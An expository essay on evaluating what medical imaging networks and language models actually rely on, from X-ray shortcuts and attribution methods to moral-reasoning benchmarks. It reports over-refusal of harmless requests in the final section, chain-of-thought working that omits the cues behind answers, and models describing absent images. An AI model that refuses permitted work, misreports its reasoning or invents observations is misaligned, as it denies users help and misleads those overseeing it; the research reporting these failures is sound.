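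Without an experiment of this kind, it is hard to tell why a network performs worse at a new hospital. The network may have relied on a local proxy, or the patients or labels may differ. At Mount Sinai, for example, an X-ray counted as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A network whose score stays steady across hospitals may also be relying on a proxy. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

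Researchers still find hospital effects in newer systems. Pathologists now use foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of tissue images and then adapted to particular diagnoses. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them and concluded that current models are not robust to these differences. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) also found that hidden features specific to a hospital can significantly affect performance at other institutions. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) suggests that the training method may be partly responsible. Most of these models learn from images without diagnoses attached, which tends to make them capture every difference between images, whether or not it matters for diagnosis.

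### Altering one feature

In 2020, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way to see what such networks learn. In their first dataset, the 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 without it came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore separated positive from negative images perfectly. They also trained networks on a second dataset, in which all the images came from one region of Spain. Both kinds of network had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from their own dataset, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other.

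To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues drew saliency maps, which colour each pixel according to its contribution to the output. The maps highlighted the lungs in some X-rays, but often also the left-right markers and the edges of the image. The researchers then tested the markers directly by swapping them between the X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50 per cent for the patient without the disease, but stayed close to 99 per cent for the other patient. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and hardly any had as large an effect as the marker. So the marker strongly influenced the output, but other features must have contributed too.

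This is the most direct test of proxy reliance, because it changes the proxy and leaves the lungs alone. Pasting anything into an X-ray may disturb a network, so the test needs the random patches as a control. The test's main limitation is that someone has to suspect the right feature first. DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at hospitals they had not trained on. If either is related to COVID-19 in both the training data and the data from other hospitals, even the score on the other hospitals' data partly reflects shortcuts.

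A developer can look for some shortcuts in a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

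However, a model might not use a shortcut that exists in the data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) demonstrates this with non-medical text. Its method finds surface patterns that correlate with a label, edits each pattern out of a passage without changing the meaning, and checks whether the classifier's output changes. Of ten patterns in one dataset, the language model BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six, although both were trained on the same data.

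Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature of a medical text by changing as little as one word. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) gave LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, hospital discharge summaries and asked whether the patient had each of 16 diseases. They asked every question twice, once describing the patient as male and once as female. Overall, the answer changed 25.1 per cent of the time. It changed for 53.5 per cent of summaries when the question was about hypertension, 35.1 per cent for diabetes and 9.7 per cent for gout.

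The results don't fit well with the defence that gender is evidence because many diseases are more common in one sex. Gout is several times more common in men than in women, yet it produced the fewest changes. And if a summary already documents diabetes and lists several prescriptions for insulin, gender adds no further evidence. A better objection is that a small model may be unstable in general. When Sakib and colleagues reworded the prompt, the overall figure fell to 21.2 per cent. A control like the random patches, such as changing an equally irrelevant word, would show how many of the changes were due to gender in particular.

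### What LIME and SHAP can miss

Saliency maps are one of several attribution methods, which assign each feature a share of the credit for an output. Two of the best known are LIME and SHAP, which both give post hoc explanations. LIME starts from one case, such as a particular patient. It makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The formula's coefficients serve as the explanation.

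The formula describes the model only near that patient. As Babic and colleagues point out, a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. For example, a model might use only body temperature $t$ and return the risk score $(t-37)^2$, because fever and hypothermia are both dangerous. The best straight line has a slope of $+6$ near a patient at 40 degrees and $-6$ near a patient at 34 degrees. For a patient at 37 degrees the slope is zero, so the explanation would give temperature no weight, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

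SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each feature its average contribution. With two features, a marker $M$ and cloudy lungs $L$, the marker's share is

$$\phi_M = \tfrac12\big[v(M)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(M,L)-v(L)\big],$$

where $v$ is the model's average output when only the listed features are known. The shares always add up to the difference between this patient's output and the average output.

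It is hard to work out $v$ when a feature is missing, because the model still needs a value for it. Suppose a model returns 1 if an X-ray has the marker and 0 if it doesn't, and ignores the lungs. Half the patients have both the marker and cloudy lungs, and the other half have neither. One version of SHAP fills in the missing feature using its correlation with the known one. Cloudy lungs then imply the marker, so $v(L)$ is 1, and for a patient with both features, the marker and the lungs each get a credit of 0.25. A doctor would wrongly conclude that the model had partly relied on the lungs. Another version ignores the correlation when it fills in the missing feature. It correctly gives the marker 0.5 and the lungs 0. However, it runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, and a more complicated model might behave strangely on them.

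Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, are more optimistic about explanations from a second, simpler model. They accept such explanations if the simpler model has high fidelity, meaning that it closely represents how the original reaches its results. They leave open whether this is achievable for the models most worth using. But fidelity is hard to check by comparing outputs. In the example above, a simple model that used only the lungs would match the original for every patient and still be completely wrong about what the original relied on. An attribution is therefore best treated as a suggestion about which feature to alter next, which is how DeGrave and colleagues treated their saliency maps.

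### Removing or replacing the image

Many current systems accept an image with a written question, and developers measure how many questions they answer correctly. If a system does nearly as well without the image, the text alone must be enough to answer many of the questions. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested six models with and without images: GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-VL2. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored 80.9 per cent with images and 67.6 per cent without them. On questions from *JAMA*, another journal, removing the images made little difference to the scores.

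In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on six sets of questions about images, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with them. Guessing explains part of this, since a model that scores 60 per cent on four-option questions would keep 42 per cent of its accuracy by choosing at random. The researchers also took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large collection about chest X-rays. On held-out questions it beat every leading model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average, which guessing can't explain.

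The models also seldom mentioned that anything was missing. When Asadi and colleagues asked about images they had not supplied, the leading models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time on average. With the kind of instructions that testers commonly add, most did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images, 200 times for each type of image. It reported disease more often than no disease, and its diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. Someone whose photograph failed to upload might therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

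Asking a model to guess without the image is a common way to identify questions that don't need one. But GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the prompt implied that the image was there, so this screening misses some questions that a model can answer from the text.

A missing-image test mainly shows whether the questions can be answered without the image. A system that answers from the text when it has nothing else might still rely on the image when there is one. To test for this, researchers can keep the question fixed and substitute another patient's image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, using eight systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a particular finding. They replaced the original X-ray with one that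 had the same correct answer, which should have left the system's answer unchanged, and separately with one that had the opposite correct answer, which should have changed it. The table shows how often the systems changed answers that were originally correct.

| System | Accuracy on all questions | Changed when the correct answer stayed the same | Changed when the correct answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
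| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 72.2%* | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (question only) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (question only) | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |

*RAD-DINO answered only the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present.

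LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical system, answered yes to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. When the image was swapped, Mistral changed its answers about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed. A test with only the second swap, which should change the answer, would have suggested that Mistral made some use of the X-ray. The remaining systems did use the X-ray, but each kept roughly half of its correct answers after a swap had made them wrong.

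The accuracy scores alone would have hidden most of this. MedGemma-27B-text, which never receives an image, was more accurate than two systems that do. On a group of 452 questions for which the right answer was always yes, it scored 91.8 per cent, more than Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate of the systems that received both image and question. Gemma-4-26B did better on the questions that required the image, but only by 10.4 points when positive and negative cases counted equally. Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The systems had been no more confident in the correct answers that depended on this region than in their other correct answers, so their confidence would not have revealed the difference either. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86 and 82 per cent, while the systems scored between 50 and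 73.

Anyone can download the weights of all eight of these systems. The commercial models in the missing-image studies date from 2025 or earlier and already have successors, so their figures may not describe today's best models. Models do seem to have become better at interpreting medical images. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (October 2026) tested whether models could tell if medical images were correctly aligned, and only the most recent ones did well in most versions of the task. When the images were presented as contours, even the best model was right no more than 75 per cent of the time without task-specific training. The study measured what models can do with an image, but not whether they use the image when the text already suggests an answer.

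### Looking inside the network

Changing the input shows that an output depends on a feature, but not how. To learn how, researchers can examine the numbers inside the network. They often start by checking whether a simple classifier can recover a feature, such as the patient's gender, from these numbers. As with the forces on the simulated planets, recovering the feature shows only that the numbers contain the information, not that the model uses it.

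To find out whether a network uses a patient's gender, researchers can run it on two records that differ only in gender and copy some of the internal numbers from one run into the other. If the answer switches, the copied numbers carry something that affects the output and varies with gender. Sakib and colleagues cite a 2025 study that located and altered gender information inside language models in a similar way. Unlike changing the input, this method can trace an influence to a particular part of the network. But the copied numbers may carry more than gender, and they may put the network into a state that no real record would produce.

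Most methods of correcting a model from the inside also require someone to know which feature is causing trouble. Sakib and colleagues developed theirs, in October 2026, to work without that knowledge. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and their method converts the state after each layer $\ell$ into a preference between two answers,

$$m_\ell = z_\ell[\text{Yes}] - z_\ell[\text{No}],$$

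where $z_\ell$ is the score that each answer would get if processing stopped there. The method compares an early layer with the last one. If both favour the same answer and the preference has grown enough, it strengthens that answer. If both favour "yes" but the preference has hardly grown, it pushes towards "no". In all other cases it leaves the answer alone. The correction itself changes only the final scores of the two answers, so it is less invasive than rewriting the network's internal states.

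On the discharge summaries, the method corrected 17.7 per cent of LLaMA's errors and turned 1.3 per cent of its correct answers into errors. It fixed 19.8 per cent of the errors that disappeared when the stated gender changed, but only 4.9 per cent of those that occurred with either gender. The share of answers that changed with gender fell from 25.1 to 21.5 per cent across all diseases and from 53.5 to 38.0 per cent for hypertension, though it rose for two diseases. Two older methods, which shift a network's internal states in a direction learned from paired examples, barely improved the results.

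These are real improvements, but more than a third of the corrected model's answers about hypertension still depended on a word that should not matter. Sakib and colleagues found that the method also reduced errors in two other models, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. All three are much smaller than the leading models, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested larger ones.

### Unfamiliar features that may be valid

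It is easy to see that a left-right marker is not a sign of disease, but other features are harder to judge because nobody knows what they are. Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays and other X-ray images, including those from hospitals outside the training data. They ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and the AUC was 0.81 for mammograms.

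Gichoya and colleagues then tried to explain the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Removing any one of nine squares from the X-ray made little difference, and in most cases the networks did nearly as well with a single square as with the whole image. They still performed well when filters had degraded the X-rays so badly that no anatomy was recognisable. They also did well when all the images came from one hospital and one type of equipment, so differences between hospitals don't fully explain the result.

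This study shows that removing race from the inputs does not prevent a network from using it, because the image still contains that information. The study trained its networks to predict race, so it doesn't show that a network trained to detect pneumonia uses race. The finding also does not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart and found that networks could predict age and sex, including at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

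Removing every feature that surprises doctors would discard some useful ones. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes networks that predict blood pressure, smoking and major heart problems from photographs of the retina, and another that predicts patients' pain from knee X-rays. The pain network may help to reduce previously unexplained racial disparities in pain. Lim and colleagues describe a model that linked creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys, to how well patients with cardiac arrest did when a machine took over the work of their heart and lungs. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for choosing whom to treat this way, although the reason for the link still needs investigation.

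In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations, often invisible to people, that cause a network to give a wrong answer. He reviews research suggesting that networks may be detecting features that predict the right answer but that people cannot make sense of, rather than responding to noise. Such a feature might be a real pattern in the world that is worth investigating, or it might be an artefact of the way networks process data. Predictive success alone does not settle which it is, so Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of the artefacts that deep learning produces.

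A feature can be useful even if it is an artefact. On an ultrasound scan, a gallstone produces a dark streak behind it because the sound can't pass through the stone. The streak doesn't exist in the patient's body, but doctors can safely use it to recognise gallstones because they know what causes it and when it might mislead them. An unexplained feature is risky because nobody knows under what conditions it will stop working.

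Several kinds of evidence could help to distinguish an undiscovered sign of disease from a trace of hospital routine. If researchers scanned the same patients on two machines, a feature of the body should appear in both sets of images, while a feature of the equipment should change with the machine. They could also check whether the feature appears before doctors suspect the disease and whether it grows stronger or weaker as the disease does. One test isn't enough. A chest tube, for example, would appear in scans from both machines and at every hospital, but not in scans taken before the diagnosis. The most convincing evidence would be a mechanism, such as a change in tissue that a biopsy could confirm.

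## Whether language models respond to moral reasons

A language model can give reasons for its answer. A network that reads chest X-rays returns only a probability, so people have to work out which parts of the image produced it. If a doctor asks which of two patients should get the last intensive-care bed, a language model may discuss need, prognosis and fairness before recommending one. Testers can then grade both the reasons and the recommendation. But the reasons are also output from the network, and they may be excellent even if something else determined the recommendation, such as which patient the doctor mentioned first.

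### The facsimile problem

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Performance is weak evidence of competence because of what the paper calls the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) explains that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to express.

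Good answers to well-known dilemmas can't rule out a facsimile, because models have trained on those dilemmas and on what people have written about them. Haas and colleagues therefore want unfamiliar cases designed to expose one. In one of theirs, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The son would be both the child's father and its half-brother, which sounds like incest, but no relatives have sex with each other. A model that objected to incest here would be responding to how the story sounds. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed one of the paper's authors, gives a simpler example. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party, and whether it is Monday or Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model should change its verdict because of the party but not because of the day.

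Language models can learn surface patterns in place of content. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, trained three models on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each subject its own sentence patterns. When a question used its own subject's pattern, the models were right 90 to 94 per cent of the time, even when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites. When questions about the same facts used another subject's pattern, accuracy fell to between 40 and 56 per cent.

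In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defines a related idea, normative competence, as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. He divides it into analytical and practical competence. Analytical competence is recognising and understanding reasons, and so knowing which actions they support. Practical competence is being disposed to take those actions. People can have one without the other. A nurse may know why she ought to report a colleague's mistake and still keep quiet, and someone else may treat people well without being able to explain why. Lazar says that his group has so far worked mostly on analytical competence.

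Moral performance, in the terms used earlier, is agreement between a model's outputs and the moral reasons, and moral competence requires at least that the outputs depend on those reasons. No test of outputs can settle the further question of whether a model could have motivating reasons or deserve credit for acting on them.

### Finding the features that matter

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, criticise existing evaluations for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgements. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) instead examined the steps that lead to a judgement. They gave six models and a group of ordinary people 12 short dilemmas from earlier research, and asked them to identify the morally relevant features of each, weight them, explain why they matter, reach an overall judgement and say what else they would want to know. Another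 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did worse than the human respondents at any task, and four of the six did significantly better at identifying the relevant features.

Published dilemmas make it easy to identify the morally relevant features because they already leave out irrelevant details. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 unpublished stories, removed morally loaded words and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. On these stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered. The other three models did about as well as people.

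The size of the reversal is easier to judge as a probability. Kilov and colleagues estimate a number $\beta$ for each model, from which the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}.$$

In the first experiment, GPT-4o had the best result for identifying features, with a $\beta$ of 0.33, so judges would prefer its answer 58 per cent of the time. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the worst, with a $\beta$ of −0.35. This is a moderate disadvantage, since judges would still prefer its answer 41 per cent of the time.

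The irrelevant details may not explain all of the difference, because the second experiment also used different stories, human respondents and judges. In both experiments the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each story, which made the human standard harder to beat. Professional philosophers took part in the second experiment and did no better than the other respondents. Perhaps philosophers are no better at this kind of analysis, or perhaps the judges, who were not philosophers, could not recognise a better one.

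Lazar describes a larger follow-up with 1,000 computer-generated cases. The models identified the relevant features of each case, then did so again after the researchers added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat transcript or distracting passages. The two lists agreed closely. The additions badly confused a very small model, which shows that the test could detect failure. Lazar concludes that picking out the relevant features of a written case seems basically solved. He also concedes that the test may be too easy, because anyone who has reduced a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of deciding what matters in it.

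### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to grade moral reasoning itself. In some of its 1,000 dilemmas, a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system must act. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy listed at least 20 things that a good analysis should include or avoid, and a second expert reviewed the list. The lists contain 23,018 criteria in total, with weights from −3 to +3. A language model checks an analysis against each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria handled correctly. If a list had one criterion worth +3, one worth +2 and one worth −3 for illegal advice, an analysis that met only the first and avoided the illegal advice would score 6 out of 8, or 75 per cent.

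Leading models score between about 60 and 75 per cent. As a check on the rubrics, Chiu and colleagues also asked experts to write analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. The analyses meant to be of high quality averaged 53 per cent on the same measure, and a second set that argued for the opposite conclusions averaged 55 per cent. A careful analysis can therefore leave out much of what a rubric lists. The gap doesn't show that the models reason better than the experts, because longer texts have more chances to meet a criterion.

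Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark gave models and philosophers different tasks. The philosophers wrote rubrics listing everything an analysis should cover, while the models wrote a single analysis. Zhu and Lazar also had models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, and measured how much of the human rubrics these captured. Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics captured 89.0 per cent, GPT-5.4's 88.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6 per cent. The same models' ordinary analyses had scored 70.9, 68.2 and 71.9 per cent.

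This is good evidence that the low scores did not come from ignorance of the relevant considerations. Zhu and Lazar's other findings are less convincing. On another set of 100 dilemmas, the models' rubrics contained 5,748 points missing from the philosophers' rubrics, which contained 2,542 points missing from the models'. However, most of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom, framing or the limits of one's knowledge, such as a reminder to separate facts from assumptions. On consequences, duties, rights and roles combined, the models added 1,448 points and the philosophers 1,330.

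Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 rewrite every human criterion that it judged too specific, and a second model reviewed the changes. This altered 44 per cent of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. They point out that the benchmark's instructions call for criteria that most good answers would meet. But a more general criterion is also easier to meet with a general remark. On the rewritten rubrics, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the new version hardly separates weak models from strong ones.

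Writing a rubric also doesn't require a model to decide a case. A model can list a patient's refusal of treatment as a critical consideration and still recommend the treatment in a real case. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models' judgements are based on the right sort of reasons.

### Irrelevant stories and changed verdicts

A more direct test of whether a language model responds to moral reasons is to change a morally irrelevant detail and see whether its verdict changes. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 pleasant, neutral and unpleasant stories and images that were irrelevant to the dilemmas they used. A story might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They placed each one before a dilemma and measured how much the model's probabilities for its possible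 answers changed.

In dilemmas with no clear answer, written distractors moved the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The models were small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, and OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the right action by 30 points for the most affected model, Llama 3.2 3B. In a separate test of everyday situations, unpleasant stories raised by 48 points the probability that Gemma 3 4B would call someone's behaviour wrong.

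In the clear-cut cases, the probability of the right action was at most 9 points lower after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one, so most of Llama's 30-point fall came from adding a story of any kind. The model was still responding to something irrelevant, since getting ready for work has no more bearing on a hit-and-run than a bad smell does. However, a shift in probability can leave the verdict unchanged. If the probability of helping the victim falls from 95 to 65 per cent, a model that always gives its most probable answer will still recommend helping.

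Llama 3.2 3B was also among the models that wrote rubrics for Zhu and Lazar. Its rubrics captured 81.2 per cent of the human criteria, only slightly less than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A model can therefore list most of the morally relevant features of a dilemma and still be easily swayed by irrelevant ones. The two studies used different dilemmas, and Llama 3.2 3B is very small by current standards, so leading models may not have the same gap. Still, a high rubric score cannot establish that a model's verdicts depend on the reasons it lists. The gap between listing reasons and acting on them may also explain why Lazar's follow-up found so little effect from distractors. That study checked whether the models still identified the same features, while Shaw and colleagues checked what the models chose.

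### Checking stated reasons against actual influence

Many language models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. To test it, they ask a question $q$, then ask it again with an added cue $c$ that points to a particular answer $b$, such as a remark that a professor favours $b$. If the model switches to $b$, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the working mentions it. The measure of interest is

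$$\Pr\big(\text{working mentions } c \,\big|\, a(q)\neq b,\; a(q+c)=b\big),$$

where $a$ is the model's answer. Some answers would change anyway, because models choose their words partly at random, so the researchers also have to estimate how often that happens.

Researchers at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Working that left out the cue was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Both models are now well out of date, but more capable models are not necessarily more faithful. Henselmans and colleagues cite 2023 research that found the working of more capable models was less faithful.

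Following a cue can sometimes be reasonable. A professor's opinion is evidence, and a student might sensibly give it some weight. The fault is that the working presents the answer as the result of other considerations, so a reader can't tell how much it depended on the professor's opinion. The stated considerations may also have influenced the answer, which researchers can check by altering them, as they did with the markers on chest X-rays.

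*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested commercial and open models on job applications that differed in signals of race and sex, such as the applicant's name. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate seemed to work. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The differences also appeared when the only signal was an affiliation with a particular college, and the models' written reasoning did not reveal them.

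Each decision could still have come with an explanation that seemed sensible to the applicant, because the applicants' skills and experience were real. The influence of race and sex shows up only when someone compares many applications that are otherwise the same. An employer might want to favour some groups to make up for discrimination elsewhere, but it can't defend a policy it doesn't know it has. The researchers also found and neutralised the directions in the networks' internal states that corresponded to race and sex. This reduced the differences to less than 2.5 points, which is evidence that this information had been affecting the decisions.

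Without inserting a cue, Henselmans and colleagues (2026) compared the main type of argument in a model's working, such as an appeal to values or to consequences, with the main type in the justification that followed. Depending on the model, the type differed in 20 to 42 per cent of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences were twice as common in the justifications (16 per cent) as in the working (8 per cent). A change of argument does not prove unfaithfulness, since a person may have several reasons and present the one that is easiest to explain. But anyone who read only the justifications would overestimate how often the models had reasoned from consequences. Outsiders often cannot read the full working. The researchers received GPT-5.4's working in encrypted form, and had only summaries for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

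Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, compared language models' moral justifications with their choices. They classified more than 600 responses from 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86 per cent of the responses. Some models combined high-stage justifications with choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of lower stages, a mismatch they call moral decoupling. This evidence is fairly weak because language models assigned the stages, and because Kohlberg's theory classifies people by how they justify a choice rather than by what they choose. In his best-known dilemma, a man can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife, and people at any stage may say that he should or should not steal it.

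### Testing for a consistent policy

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (September 2026), Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans propose two tests of moral competence that look for structure in a model's choices and don't require agreement on the right answers. They put nine models in charge of three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a spill. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of severity, and ran every combination 100 times.

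They score four properties of the results. A model is stable if rewording the scenario does not change how often it acts. It is decisive if it nearly always makes the same choice at a given level of severity. Its choices are monotonic if they move in one direction, or not at all, as the stakes rise. Leaving aside a correction for chance, the monotonicity score is the net change divided by the total movement. If a model intervenes in 20, 40, 30, 50 and 60 per cent of runs as the leak gets worse, the net change is 40 points and the total movement is 60, so the score is 0.67. Pareto viability is tested on extra versions of the scenario in which everyone affected prefers the same option and the relevant authority permits it. A model that picks that option in a share $c$ of runs scores $2c-1$. The overall score is the geometric mean of all four, so a zero on any one makes it zero.

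No model did well in all three jobs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 as an assistant answering questions about a financial company's data policy. Rewording alone shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of acting by 99 percentage points at one level of severity, and eight of the nine models had a spread of more than 50 points at least once. Three scenarios are too few to rank the models, but spreads this large are strong evidence that wording influenced the models' choices.

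Passing the test would tell us less about a model than failing it. A model that waited for legal review at every level of severity, even if the leak would poison a school, would be perfectly stable, decisive and monotonic, and could get a full score if it also followed the clear instructions in the extra versions. Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 on the chemical leak scenario, and Libert and colleagues report that several models did well there by deferring to the engineer whatever the stakes. Movement in either direction also counts as monotonic, so in another scenario a sales agent would lose no marks for pressing an upgrade on a confused pensioner more often as the price rose. Libert and colleagues accept this because they want a minimum standard that people with different values can share. They also warn that training models to raise the score might make them rigid.

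### Testing by critical questions

Henselmans and colleagues tested whether the same nine models could defend their verdicts on 200 dilemmas with no clear answer. One language model identified the type of argument in each response and asked the standard questions for that type. If the argument was that the truth would distress a patient, for example, the questions might include how likely the distress is and whether silence would do more harm. Two language models then judged whether the answers were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. They found at least one failure in 18.2 per cent of the defences, but the problem was hardly ever that an answer was irrelevant.

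Henselmans and colleagues conclude that, for these dilemmas, the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis is wrong, because a process that only matched surface patterns should have failed under questioning. But a good imitation might also withstand questioning. Models have trained on many examples of people defending their views, and Lazar notes that they can easily produce justifications for any side of a problem. A useful control would assign the model the opposite verdict and ask it the questions that verdict raises. If it defended both verdicts equally well, the quality of the defence would be little evidence of why it chose the first.

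The scoring may also penalise models for responding well to reasons, since qualifying a claim is often the right response to a good objection. Most failures came from answers that were too qualified to support the original claim, and outright self-contradiction was rare. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't distinguish a justified concession from an evasion.

The table compares the models' results on the two tests.

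| Model | Defences with at least one failure | Average structural score | Largest change from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.53 | 97 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.73 | 55 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.61 | 75 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.66 | 86 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.61 | 77 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.75 | 88 points |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 0.67 | 46 points |
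| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.68 | 73 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.70 | 99 points |

GPT-5.4 defended its verdicts best but had the lowest structural score, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most failures in its defences and the third-highest structural score. Nine models are too few to establish a trend, but these results show that a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. A hospital that chose a model for its persuasive answers could get one whose recommendations change when a doctor rephrases the question.

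Lazar describes a study that checks directly whether a model's verdict changes when the reasons change which option is right, which neither test does. He and two colleagues collected requests for help in getting around a rule. In one group, the rule was unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, or the case deserved an exception, and helping would have harmed nobody. In the control group, a refusal was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both groups. Grok, from xAI, helped with the harmless requests but also with many that were obviously harmful. Gemini and Claude distinguished between the groups better, though they too refused some requests that deserved help. Unlike the structural test, this one relies on moral judgements, and people may disagree about which rules are unjust. But without those judgements, a tester could not tell a model that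 recognises when a rule deserves obedience from one that refuses everybody.

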